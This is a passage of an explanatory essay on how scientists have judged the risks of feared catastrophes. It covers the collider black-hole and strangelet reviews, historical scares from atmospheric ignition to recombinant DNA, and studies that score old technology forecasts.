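Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planets were usually destroyed soon after they formed, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed rather late for a planet of its kind, so such disasters must be infrequent. They combined this with the Brookhaven comparison of natural and artificial collisions and put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year. This limit is about 2,000 times stricter than that of Dar and his colleagues, but a thousand times weaker than Kent's proposed standard.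 It depends on a model of when planets formed and on a way of reasoning about observers that philosophers still dispute.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

By 2008 the LHC was nearly ready, and the main fear had shifted to black holes. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking was wrong and tiny black holes don't evaporate, then examined what would follow.

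Most black holes from quark collisions would start with an electric charge. A charged object steadily loses energy as it passes through matter, through well-measured processes that do not depend on what is inside it. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. If such black holes can form, cosmic rays have been making them for billions of years, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun rules out this danger for charged black holes.

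A black hole might instead lose its charge. In a very strong electric field, pairs of oppositely charged particles appear out of the vacuum, and the black hole would swallow the ones that cancel its charge. This process is closely related to Hawking radiation, and nobody has a consistent theory in which black holes discharge but do not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano considered that case anyway. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity, would collide about once while crossing the Earth, and could pass through the Sun without stopping.

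They therefore turned to denser stars. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star packs even more into one about 20 km across. Both could stop neutral black holes like those the LHC might make. A neutron star's strong magnetic field drains the energy of cosmic rays before they reach the surface. But some neutron stars orbit a companion star, and cosmic rays that hit the companion could make neutral black holes that travel on into the neutron star, unaffected by the magnetic field.

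The last step was to calculate how fast a captured black hole would grow, which depends mainly on the distance below which gravity becomes stronger than usual. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more, a black hole could consume the Earth sooner, but black holes would also consume white dwarfs, and astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The harmless range and the ruled-out range overlap, so even a tenfold error in either figure would leave no dangerous case.

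Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate inside the Earth and the slowest inside stars. They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei, which produce fewer black holes, although the evidence suggested they were mainly protons. Ellis and colleagues adopted their results and concluded that the LHC posed no conceivable danger.

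By then, RHIC had supplied measurements relevant to strangelets. The numbers of different particles in its collisions matched a simple model that depends on only two quantities, the temperature and the density of protons and neutrons left in the collision zone. LHC collisions would be about as hot but would have a lower density of protons and neutrons, so they should make fewer strangelets than RHIC's, if any can exist.

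The LHC reviews have stronger physics than the RHIC reviews, but the process had a weakness. CERN's management commissioned the review by Ellis and colleagues, and four of the five panel members worked in CERN's own theory division. One of the four, Mangano, was also one of the two physicists who wrote the black-hole calculation the panel relied on.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out a problem that affects all such reviews, however good. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. What people want to know is the probability of disaster, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

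P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, so P(X|A) is 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first product is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the calculation behind the 10⁻⁹ more precise would barely change the total.

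An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important (as the bomb designers' model did before the 1954 Castle Bravo test), or its arithmetic contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often this happens. One analysis of biomedical papers suggested that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Both figures come from fields far from theoretical physics, so they show only that careful people make mistakes more often than once in a billion.

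They applied this to the limit that Dar and his colleagues derived in about 30 steps. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or 0.3%. The chance of disaster given an error would then have to be below about one in 1.5 million, or the possibility of error would add more risk than the reported 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The papers in this debate do contain errors. Kent doubled the most cautious lunar limit when he copied it, and corrected this in 2015. The Brookhaven reviewers gave a figure of 10⁻²² for gravity at RHIC, but their stated mass and size give about 3 × 10⁻³³. Their figure is too high by a factor of more than a billion, but it overstates the strength of gravity, so their conclusion still holds. These mistakes support the claim that errors are common, but they also suggest that most errors are harmless, which matters for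 the remaining term in the formula.

### What follows if an argument fails

The main disagreement is over P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word on the LHC's safety.

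The probability is probably much lower, because a mistake in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence but does not create a danger. If someone had overestimated the number of energetic cosmic rays, strange matter would be no more likely to exist, and black holes would be no less likely to evaporate. The Earth would still be destroyed only if every condition of the feared mechanism were met, and for strangelets, two of those conditions make each other less likely. A flaw in the theory of black hole evaporation would matter more, since the black hole scenario requires that black holes fail to evaporate.

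But neither LHC paper gives a figure for this probability or for the overall risk. The requirement also becomes much harder to meet if society tolerates less risk. Limiting the risk to one expected death would require a probability below 1.5 in a million, which is difficult to establish by judgment alone, so Ord and colleagues were right to ask for an argument.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that uncertainty about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true of a risk of 50%, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They reply that there is no known mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. They also apply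 their formula to their own method. Even if the method had a 90% chance of being wrong, the reported risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

The most useful reply is to build several arguments, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of failing would have a one-in-a-million chance of all failing. But independence is hard to achieve. If one assumption had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that mistake would make all three arguments fail, the chance of all three failing would be at least one in a thousand. Kent warned of this problem for RHIC, where the limits from the Moon and the supernovae relied on some of the same theory as the arguments they were meant to support.

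Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for giving three layers of argument. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should stay charged and stop in the Earth or the Sun, which have survived. If they lose their charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars would stop them. The first two arguments depend on related physics, so a discovery that black holes do not evaporate would make it more likely that they keep their charge, which would strengthen the second argument. Ellis and colleagues add that even a neutral black hole would probably become positively charged, because it would swallow protons and neutrons more readily than electrons.

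The third argument is more independent of the others, since it uses ordinary gravity at a distance and the observed ages of stars. All three share some assumptions about how black holes would form in collisions, but an error in those assumptions would usually affect cosmic rays and colliders alike. Together, the arguments support a much lower probability of a black hole disaster at the LHC than any one of them could alone. There are fewer arguments against a strangelet disaster, and the most valuable one uses measurements from RHIC.

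### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC also went to court, as Johnson (2009) describes in *The Black Hole Case*. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, a lawsuit to stop the machine, for lack of jurisdiction. By the end of 2009 no court had ruled on the substance of any such claim. CERN has immunity from legal process in France and Switzerland. American law usually bars lawsuits against federal agencies over decisions of this kind, and the main exception allows only compensation after the damage, which would be worthless here.

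A court that did hear the case would have struggled to find a neutral expert because, as Johnson notes, anyone qualified to testify would either want a career in physics or be afraid of the black hole. The lawsuits therefore provide no evidence for or against the danger, but they show that nobody outside physics had the power to check the reviews.

### What years of running have added

RHIC ran for about a quarter of a century, and the LHC has collided protons at high energy since 2010. The absence of a disaster so far adds very little to the case for safety. At 95% confidence, 25 quiet years would exclude only a yearly risk above about 11%, and they exclude even less after accounting for the selection effect, since nobody would be alive to record the other outcome. Some of the feared disasters are also slow. In the least favourable theories, a black hole would take at least a hundred thousand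 years to consume the Earth, so there would be nothing to see yet.

Measurements from these machines have added much more. Data from RHIC tested the model of how particles form in heavy collisions and lowered the estimated chance of producing strangelets at the LHC. LHC experiments have searched for extra dimensions by looking for collisions in which energy disappears, as it would if gravity carried some away. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) reports that these searches had put the Planck mass, the energy at which gravity would become strong, above 3.5 TeV.

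They also estimate that in six dimensions a true black hole needs at least five times the Planck mass, which now comes to more than 17 TeV. The LHC's collisions reach at most 14 TeV. On that estimate, the LHC can't make the black holes people feared, whether or not Hawking was right that black holes evaporate. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows exactly how gravity behaves near the threshold, but it doesn't depend on the arguments from cosmic rays and white dwarfs.

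### A collider of 100 TeV

CERN has studied a much larger successor to the Large Hadron Collider that would collide protons at up to 100 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov examined whether the black-hole argument still holds at that energy. They found that in theories with seven or more dimensions, a black hole would take longer than the lifetime of the Solar System to consume the Earth. Theories with five dimensions would allow a danger only under very finely adjusted assumptions, so they concentrated on six.

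They could rule out stable charged black holes, because a white dwarf would stop all of them. The calculation requires only about 15 in every million of the relevant cosmic rays to be protons, and observatories have found a far higher proportion. Neutral black holes were harder to rule out. The matter along a white dwarf's diameter weighs 3.8 × 10¹⁶ grams per square centimetre, about five million times as much as along the Earth's, but the amount needed to stop a black hole rises steeply with the Planck mass. Above a Planck mass of 7.3 TeV, even a white dwarf would not reliably stop one. The collider could still produce black holes at Planck masses up to nearly 14 TeV, so white dwarfs provide no evidence about theories in that range.

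Their work also corrected Giddings and Mangano, who had estimated how many black holes the Earth would capture by assuming that all of them had the lowest possible mass. At 100 TeV, this simplification would miss between 30% and 50% of the captured black holes. It understated the risk in a paper that otherwise chose cautious assumptions, but the error is far too small to affect the LHC's safety margin.

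The remaining loophole matters only if extra dimensions exist in the right number and size, and black holes do not evaporate through Hawking radiation but still lose their charge. Even then, the growth formulas that Sokolov and Pshirkov use imply that a black hole with a Planck mass of 7.3 TeV would take at least 2.7 million years to consume the Earth. Better knowledge of which nuclei make up cosmic rays would raise the limit from white dwarfs only to 7.4 TeV. Old neutron stars near the centre of the galaxy, or neutrinos with more than ten times the highest energy yet detected when they wrote, could close the loophole. CERN does not expect to run such a collider before the 2070s, so astronomers have several decades to look for them.

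## Case histories of other feared catastrophes

Scientists had investigated feared catastrophes before the collider reviews. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the air. Over the next three decades, scientists warned about a strange form of water, microbes from the Moon and genetically altered bacteria. None of these catastrophes happened, for reasons that differ from case to case and are still partly disputed for the bacteria.

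### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat some air enough to start this reaction, which would then heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. In a 1991 interview transcribed in the journalist Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe said, he did a quick calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

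Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and exaggerated the danger wherever their knowledge was uncertain. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 MeV, the yield of the most energetic reaction they considered likely. On those assumptions, air at a temperature of *T* MeV gains about 0.42 × √*T* million MeV a second for each nitrogen nucleus. At 10 MeV, or 116 billion °C, the gain is 1.3 million MeV a second.

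Like a fusion plasma, air that hot loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the surrounding air without heating it much. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. A fire can sustain itself only if this factor is below 1. It is very large at low temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. They called this decline the one disquieting feature of their result.

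A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, but no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near 10 MeV. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air or water around an atomic bomb reached about a million degrees, which is about 100,000 times too cool. The hot region would also have to be large, because the fastest particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air and would carry their energy out of a smaller fireball. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV takes as much energy as 18,000 megatons of TNT, and the bomb of 1945 released about 0.02 megatons.

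Another nitrogen reaction makes carbon and oxygen, which stop within about seven metres. Heating the nuclei in a sphere that small takes only about 33 megatons, less than the Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb released in 1961, although only a small part of a bomb's energy would go into the nuclei. But this reaction releases about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the safety factor to about 2.7, so the fire would still go out. The case for the safety of the largest bombs therefore relied mainly on the energy losses. Konopinski and his colleagues had found that a large fireball is safer still because its electrons also lose energy to the light passing through it.

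They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they left open a distant chance that air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Bethe wrote for the public that spring, when the Navy was planning an underwater test and people feared for the oceans. The Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman had told him that, to an outsider, the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Bethe answered that hydrogen takes billions of years to burn at the centre of a star, where he put the temperature at 20 million degrees. Water at that temperature would lose heat by radiation about 10²⁶ times faster than the most likely reactions could supply it. He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers inferred the temperatures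 inside them from theory. He also insisted on a new calculation before any test of an improved bomb.

### Three in a million

The public heard of the fear mainly through a risk estimate that the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959. She wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which anyone could derive one.

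In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, repeated Buck's figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and warned that a bomb might ignite the air and the sea. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested that ordinary hydrogen in the ocean might react. The journal's editor ended the exchange by noting that such a reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

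Bethe gave conflicting explanations of Compton's figure. In 1976 he said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected Buck. If so, a leader of the bomb project chose a number for about the largest risk he could accept without calculating it. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

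Dudley had wanted someone to repeat the calculation with modern computers, and the government asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to look into it. Batzel (1975), the laboratory's director, described the results in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. For the air, his staff assumed a 375-megaton explosion and reaction rates well above any measured rate. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. For the sea, they assumed a 500-megaton explosion and more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. The burning added 0.006%, and it would not sustain itself even in a sea of pure heavy water.

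Bethe's word "impossible" calls for the same caution as the collider reviews, since it describes the risk only if the argument is sound. But by 1975 the argument had much better support. Experimenters had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, which the physicists of 1946 had lacked, and the results agreed with the theory Bethe had relied on. In 1979 two Livermore physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take an explosion of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

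Calculations therefore set an upper limit on this danger, and later measurements confirmed that it had never existed. The hundreds of atmospheric nuclear tests that caused no catastrophe are much weaker evidence, because most were far too small to reveal a danger that appears only at tens or thousands of megatons.

### Castle Bravo and the error in a bomb calculation

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

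For decades the accepted explanation was that the designers had left out a reaction in the fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. They knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, but had supposedly ignored the same possibility in lithium-7. Ord and colleagues use the test as their example of a model that was too narrow, and say that lithium-7 supplied most of the explosion's energy.

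Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Staff at Los Alamos, where both work, recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the 1954 calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be known. Their paper doesn't include the new calculations, so outsiders can't check them in detail. But the two laboratories' results agree, and no comparable calculation supports the older explanation.

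The old explanation was plausible because the designers knew little about lithium-7. On the day of the test, a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of how readily fast neutrons make tritium from it. The estimate was about a sixth of the modern value, but by July his colleagues had nearly the right figure. This timing made lithium-7 seem an obvious explanation, and internal documents and popular histories repeated the story for seventy years.

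Bravo is still a good example of an expert calculation that went badly wrong, even though nobody can now say which part failed. Its yield was two to four times the prediction, an error larger than the safety factor of 1.6 in the ignition report. Bravo would be a good reason to doubt the safety of the atmosphere if that factor had been the only margin, but the other margins were much larger. The factor also came from deliberately exaggerated reaction rates, whereas the bomb designers were trying to predict the yield accurately.

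### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in very thin glass and quartz tubes and got a liquid that behaved oddly. Boris Deryagin, a leading physical chemist in Moscow, took up the work. He and others reported that the liquid was up to 40% denser than water, much more viscous, and still liquid far below 0 °C. In June 1969 a group of American chemists published infrared spectra that matched no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, which they named polywater.

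In October 1969 Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned in Nature that polywater might be the most dangerous material on Earth. If it was more stable than ordinary water, a small amount could act as a seed and convert any water it touched, including the oceans. He wanted laboratories to handle it like a deadly virus until there was positive evidence that it was safe. Experiments seemed to support him, because in a sealed tube the liquid thought to be polywater grew while ordinary water nearby shrank.

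A drop of salt water in a closed tube would also grow by drawing vapour from pure water. Dissolved impurities slow evaporation, so vapour leaves the pure water and condenses on the impure drop. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Laboratories analysed samples of polywater and found large amounts of sodium and other contaminants. Rousseau then showed that his own sweat had an infrared spectrum very similar to polywater's. In 1973 Deryagin conceded that impurities explained polywater's strange properties.

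Polywater never existed, so it posed no danger. Donahoe's conclusion followed from his premises, and the first published analysis from Bell Laboratories appeared only five months after his letter. Chemists settled the matter by testing those premises, which was easy because they already had samples in their laboratories. The fact that no ocean had turned to polywater by 1973 would have been weak evidence on its own that it was safe, since few laboratories had made the supposed substance and each had only a tiny amount.

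A better argument from nature was available in 1969. Quartz is one of the most common minerals, and moist air has been condensing in its cracks for billions of years. If a thin quartz tube could produce a seed that converted the oceans to polywater, one would presumably have formed naturally long ago. Like the cosmic-ray argument, this one depends on whether the natural process matches the laboratory one, and Donahoe could have replied that nobody knew exactly how the seeds formed.

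### Microbes from the Moon

In 1964 a conference of the US National Academy of Sciences advised NASA to quarantine astronauts and samples returning from the Moon. Few biologists expected life on an airless, waterless surface under intense ultraviolet light, but dormant microbes might have survived beneath it, and life on Earth might have no defence against them. The astronomer Carl Sagan said one might be 99% sure that Apollo 11 would bring back no organisms, but that the remaining 1% was too large to ignore.

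NASA built a laboratory in Houston with sealed cabinets and filtered air. After Apollo 11 landed in the Pacific on 24 July 1969, the astronauts put on isolation suits, travelled in a sealed trailer and stayed in quarantine until 10 August. Technicians exposed mice, quail, shrimp, oysters and many plants to lunar dust and found no sign of infection. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14, in 1971.

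NASA's precautions against lunar microbes had large gaps. When Apollo 11 returned, a swimmer opened the capsule's hatch at sea to pass in the isolation suits, so any airborne microbes could have escaped before the quarantine began. In a 2023 study of NASA's records, published in the journal Isis, the historian Dagomar Degroot found that sealed cabinets and other equipment in the Houston laboratory repeatedly leaked, exposing two dozen workers to lunar material. He also found that officials knew of many of the weaknesses and played them down. He concluded that the quarantine appeared to succeed only because there was nothing to contain.

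His finding makes the absence of harm more informative, because the better a precaution works, the less we can learn from the fact that nothing went wrong. Suppose the chance of harmful lunar microbes was 1% before the flight, and that any that escaped would have caused visible harm by now. With a perfect quarantine, nothing would have happened whether or not the microbes existed, so the chance would still be 1%. If the quarantine was so poor that microbes would have escaped nine times out of ten, the absence of harm reduces the chance to about 0.1%.

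The danger from lunar microbes almost certainly never existed. Biologists found no organisms in the Apollo samples, and in 1982 scientists identified a meteorite from Antarctica as a piece of the Moon. Asteroid impacts have been throwing lunar rock to Earth for billions of years, so any hardy lunar microbe would probably have had many chances to arrive without a spacecraft. Nobody could have used the meteorite argument in 1969, and a quarantine was a reasonable response to a 1% chance of something so serious, but NASA's quarantine would probably have failed if it had been needed.

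### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and the biologist Robert Pollack warned Berg in 1971 that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes. Berg postponed the experiment.

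In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes they did not naturally have, for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Laboratories generally observed the voluntary pause.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most work with recombinant DNA could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. Some of the precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets. Others were biological, as Sydney Brenner had proposed. Roy Curtiss, for example, bred a strain of *E. coli* that bile salts kill and that needs nutrients the gut doesn't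 supply. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

The NIH began to relax its restrictions on recombinant DNA experiments in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of them. Biologists had shown by then that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* competes poorly in the human gut. They had also discovered in 1977 that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria can't remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene by accident would usually make no working protein from it. In 1979 an NIH team tested the feared mechanism directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the living bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected.

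Ordinary gene-splicing turned out to pose little or no danger. The strongest evidence from outcomes is the vast number of experiments that laboratories have done with few of the original precautions since the guidelines were relaxed. Berg wrote in 2008 that they had done so without reported incident. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the alarm had wasted time. The pause was short, but the stricter rules held back some work on animal viruses for several years.

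The experiments that Berg's group most feared are harder to classify. The NIH still requires special approval to clone genes for the deadliest toxins, or to give drug resistance to a disease-causing microbe if that could make the disease harder to treat. Because these controls remain, the lack of accidents doesn't show what would have happened without them. There is also evidence that altered microbes can be more dangerous than the originals. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were genetically resistant to mousepox, and some that had been vaccinated.

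In February 2025 several hundred people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Supporters of the original meeting usually present it as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. Critics such as Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of biology at Arizona State University, have argued that it let scientists decide which risks counted and brought in the public only afterwards. The 1975 organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, but the 2025 programme included biological weapons.

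The 2025 participants also discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged researchers not to make them. Nobody has made one, and the group thought doing so would take at least a decade. If laboratories follow the advice, the lack of an outbreak will not show whether the warning was right. Biologists can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins, which chemists can already make.

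## Scored forecasts and expert surveys

Case histories can explain why one forecast failed, but they can't show how often forecasts fail, because people mostly write about the cases that turned out to be interesting. Measuring a failure rate requires collecting many forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then scoring each one. Several teams have done this for technology forecasts made decades ago and found hit rates from 14% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

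### How researchers mark an old forecast

To score past forecasts, researchers choose a set of old documents, extract the predictions and drop any they can't assess. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how a study for the US Defense Department did this. A usable forecast had to name a technology, an event and a time frame. A forecast that driverless vehicles will do a particular supply job for an army by a given year can prove false, whereas almost any later event would seem to confirm a statement that robotics will become more important.

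The researchers then find out whether and when the event happened, and apply a rule for how far off the forecast's date can be. One rule allows an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. Homi Bhabha's twenty-year forecast of controlled fusion, made in 1955, would have passed if it had come true between 1969 and 1981.

Whether a forecast came true also depends on its wording. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. The second forecast tests whether flying cars were widely used as well as whether they could be built.

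### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a baffling one). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

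*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated were human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. A rating of 3 counted as a failure but meant that the thing might still happen, so the 55% that failed include stalled forecasts as well as refuted ones.

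About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so the forecasters could extend a trend. The economist John Kay found that some of the technologies in the same forecasts, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible and failed to appear only because nobody wanted them.

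Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Their statement that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list, of 25 less likely innovations. The book describes these as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 innovations on the main list were supposed to be more likely than these, so Kahn and Wiener must have given each a probability above 83%, but fewer than half came true. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time.

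Nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so there is no way to know whether 45% was a good score. Many entries were also vague, and the judges disagreed widely about how many had come true.

### Forecasts that had to arrive on time

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, analysed about 300 forecasts for the Defense Department using the 30% rule. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer ones 14% of the time. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced more successful forecasts than expert opinion. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, so expert opinion was better for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better for predicting when.

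The team concluded that the long-range forecasts had done worse than random guesses, but a random guess is hard to define here. If a question has three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time. The year in which a technology first appears has no fixed set of possible answers, so the score for random guessing depends on the range of years the researcher allows.

Mullins, one of the co-authors, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with forecasts of ten years or more. The foundation picked 17 documents, from a 1964 study by the RAND think tank to an American intelligence report of 2000, and one was excluded because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts, of which 761 were specific enough to check. Researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of these, and they analysed 423 after removing 12 outliers. This time forecasts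 of every length beat a random guess, and those over 20 years did no worse than ten-year forecasts.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the later forecasts were about population, food and the economy. One was the easy prediction that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. The checkers also left out more than 300 forecasts for lack of time or reliable information, and those may have been more or less accurate than the ones they checked.

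One of the forecasts, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 in about 2005. The forecast was slightly too high for 2000, but it was correct under the 30% rule because the window for a 28-year forecast runs from about 1992 to 2008. The rule can also count a good forecast as a failure. For example, an invention forecast in 1967 for 2000 would miss its window if it arrived in 1985.

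### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher average score, 0.76, for 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged them, counting a forecast as true if any advanced country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use by 2020. In 2018, Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory.

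Another measure counted a forecast as correct if it had pointed to a promising line of research that had advanced and still attracted investment, and 89% of the forecasts met it. This standard is very generous, because forecasts of fusion power would have met it in every decade since the 1950s.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | average rating from eight judges | 45% |
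| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 years ahead | event within 30% of the forecast's length from its date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years ahead or more | same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | tested prototype or better, anywhere, by the date | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti | same 81 | active and promising research | 89% |

A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another. If someone predicted in 1990 that a certain drone would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a hit, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss because 2005 is outside the window of 2011 to 2029.

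The Army's forecasts show the same split as Kahn and Wiener's. Those about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how one counts half-right forecasts. Two studies with different forecasters, decades and judges found this split, which makes it the best-supported finding in the literature.

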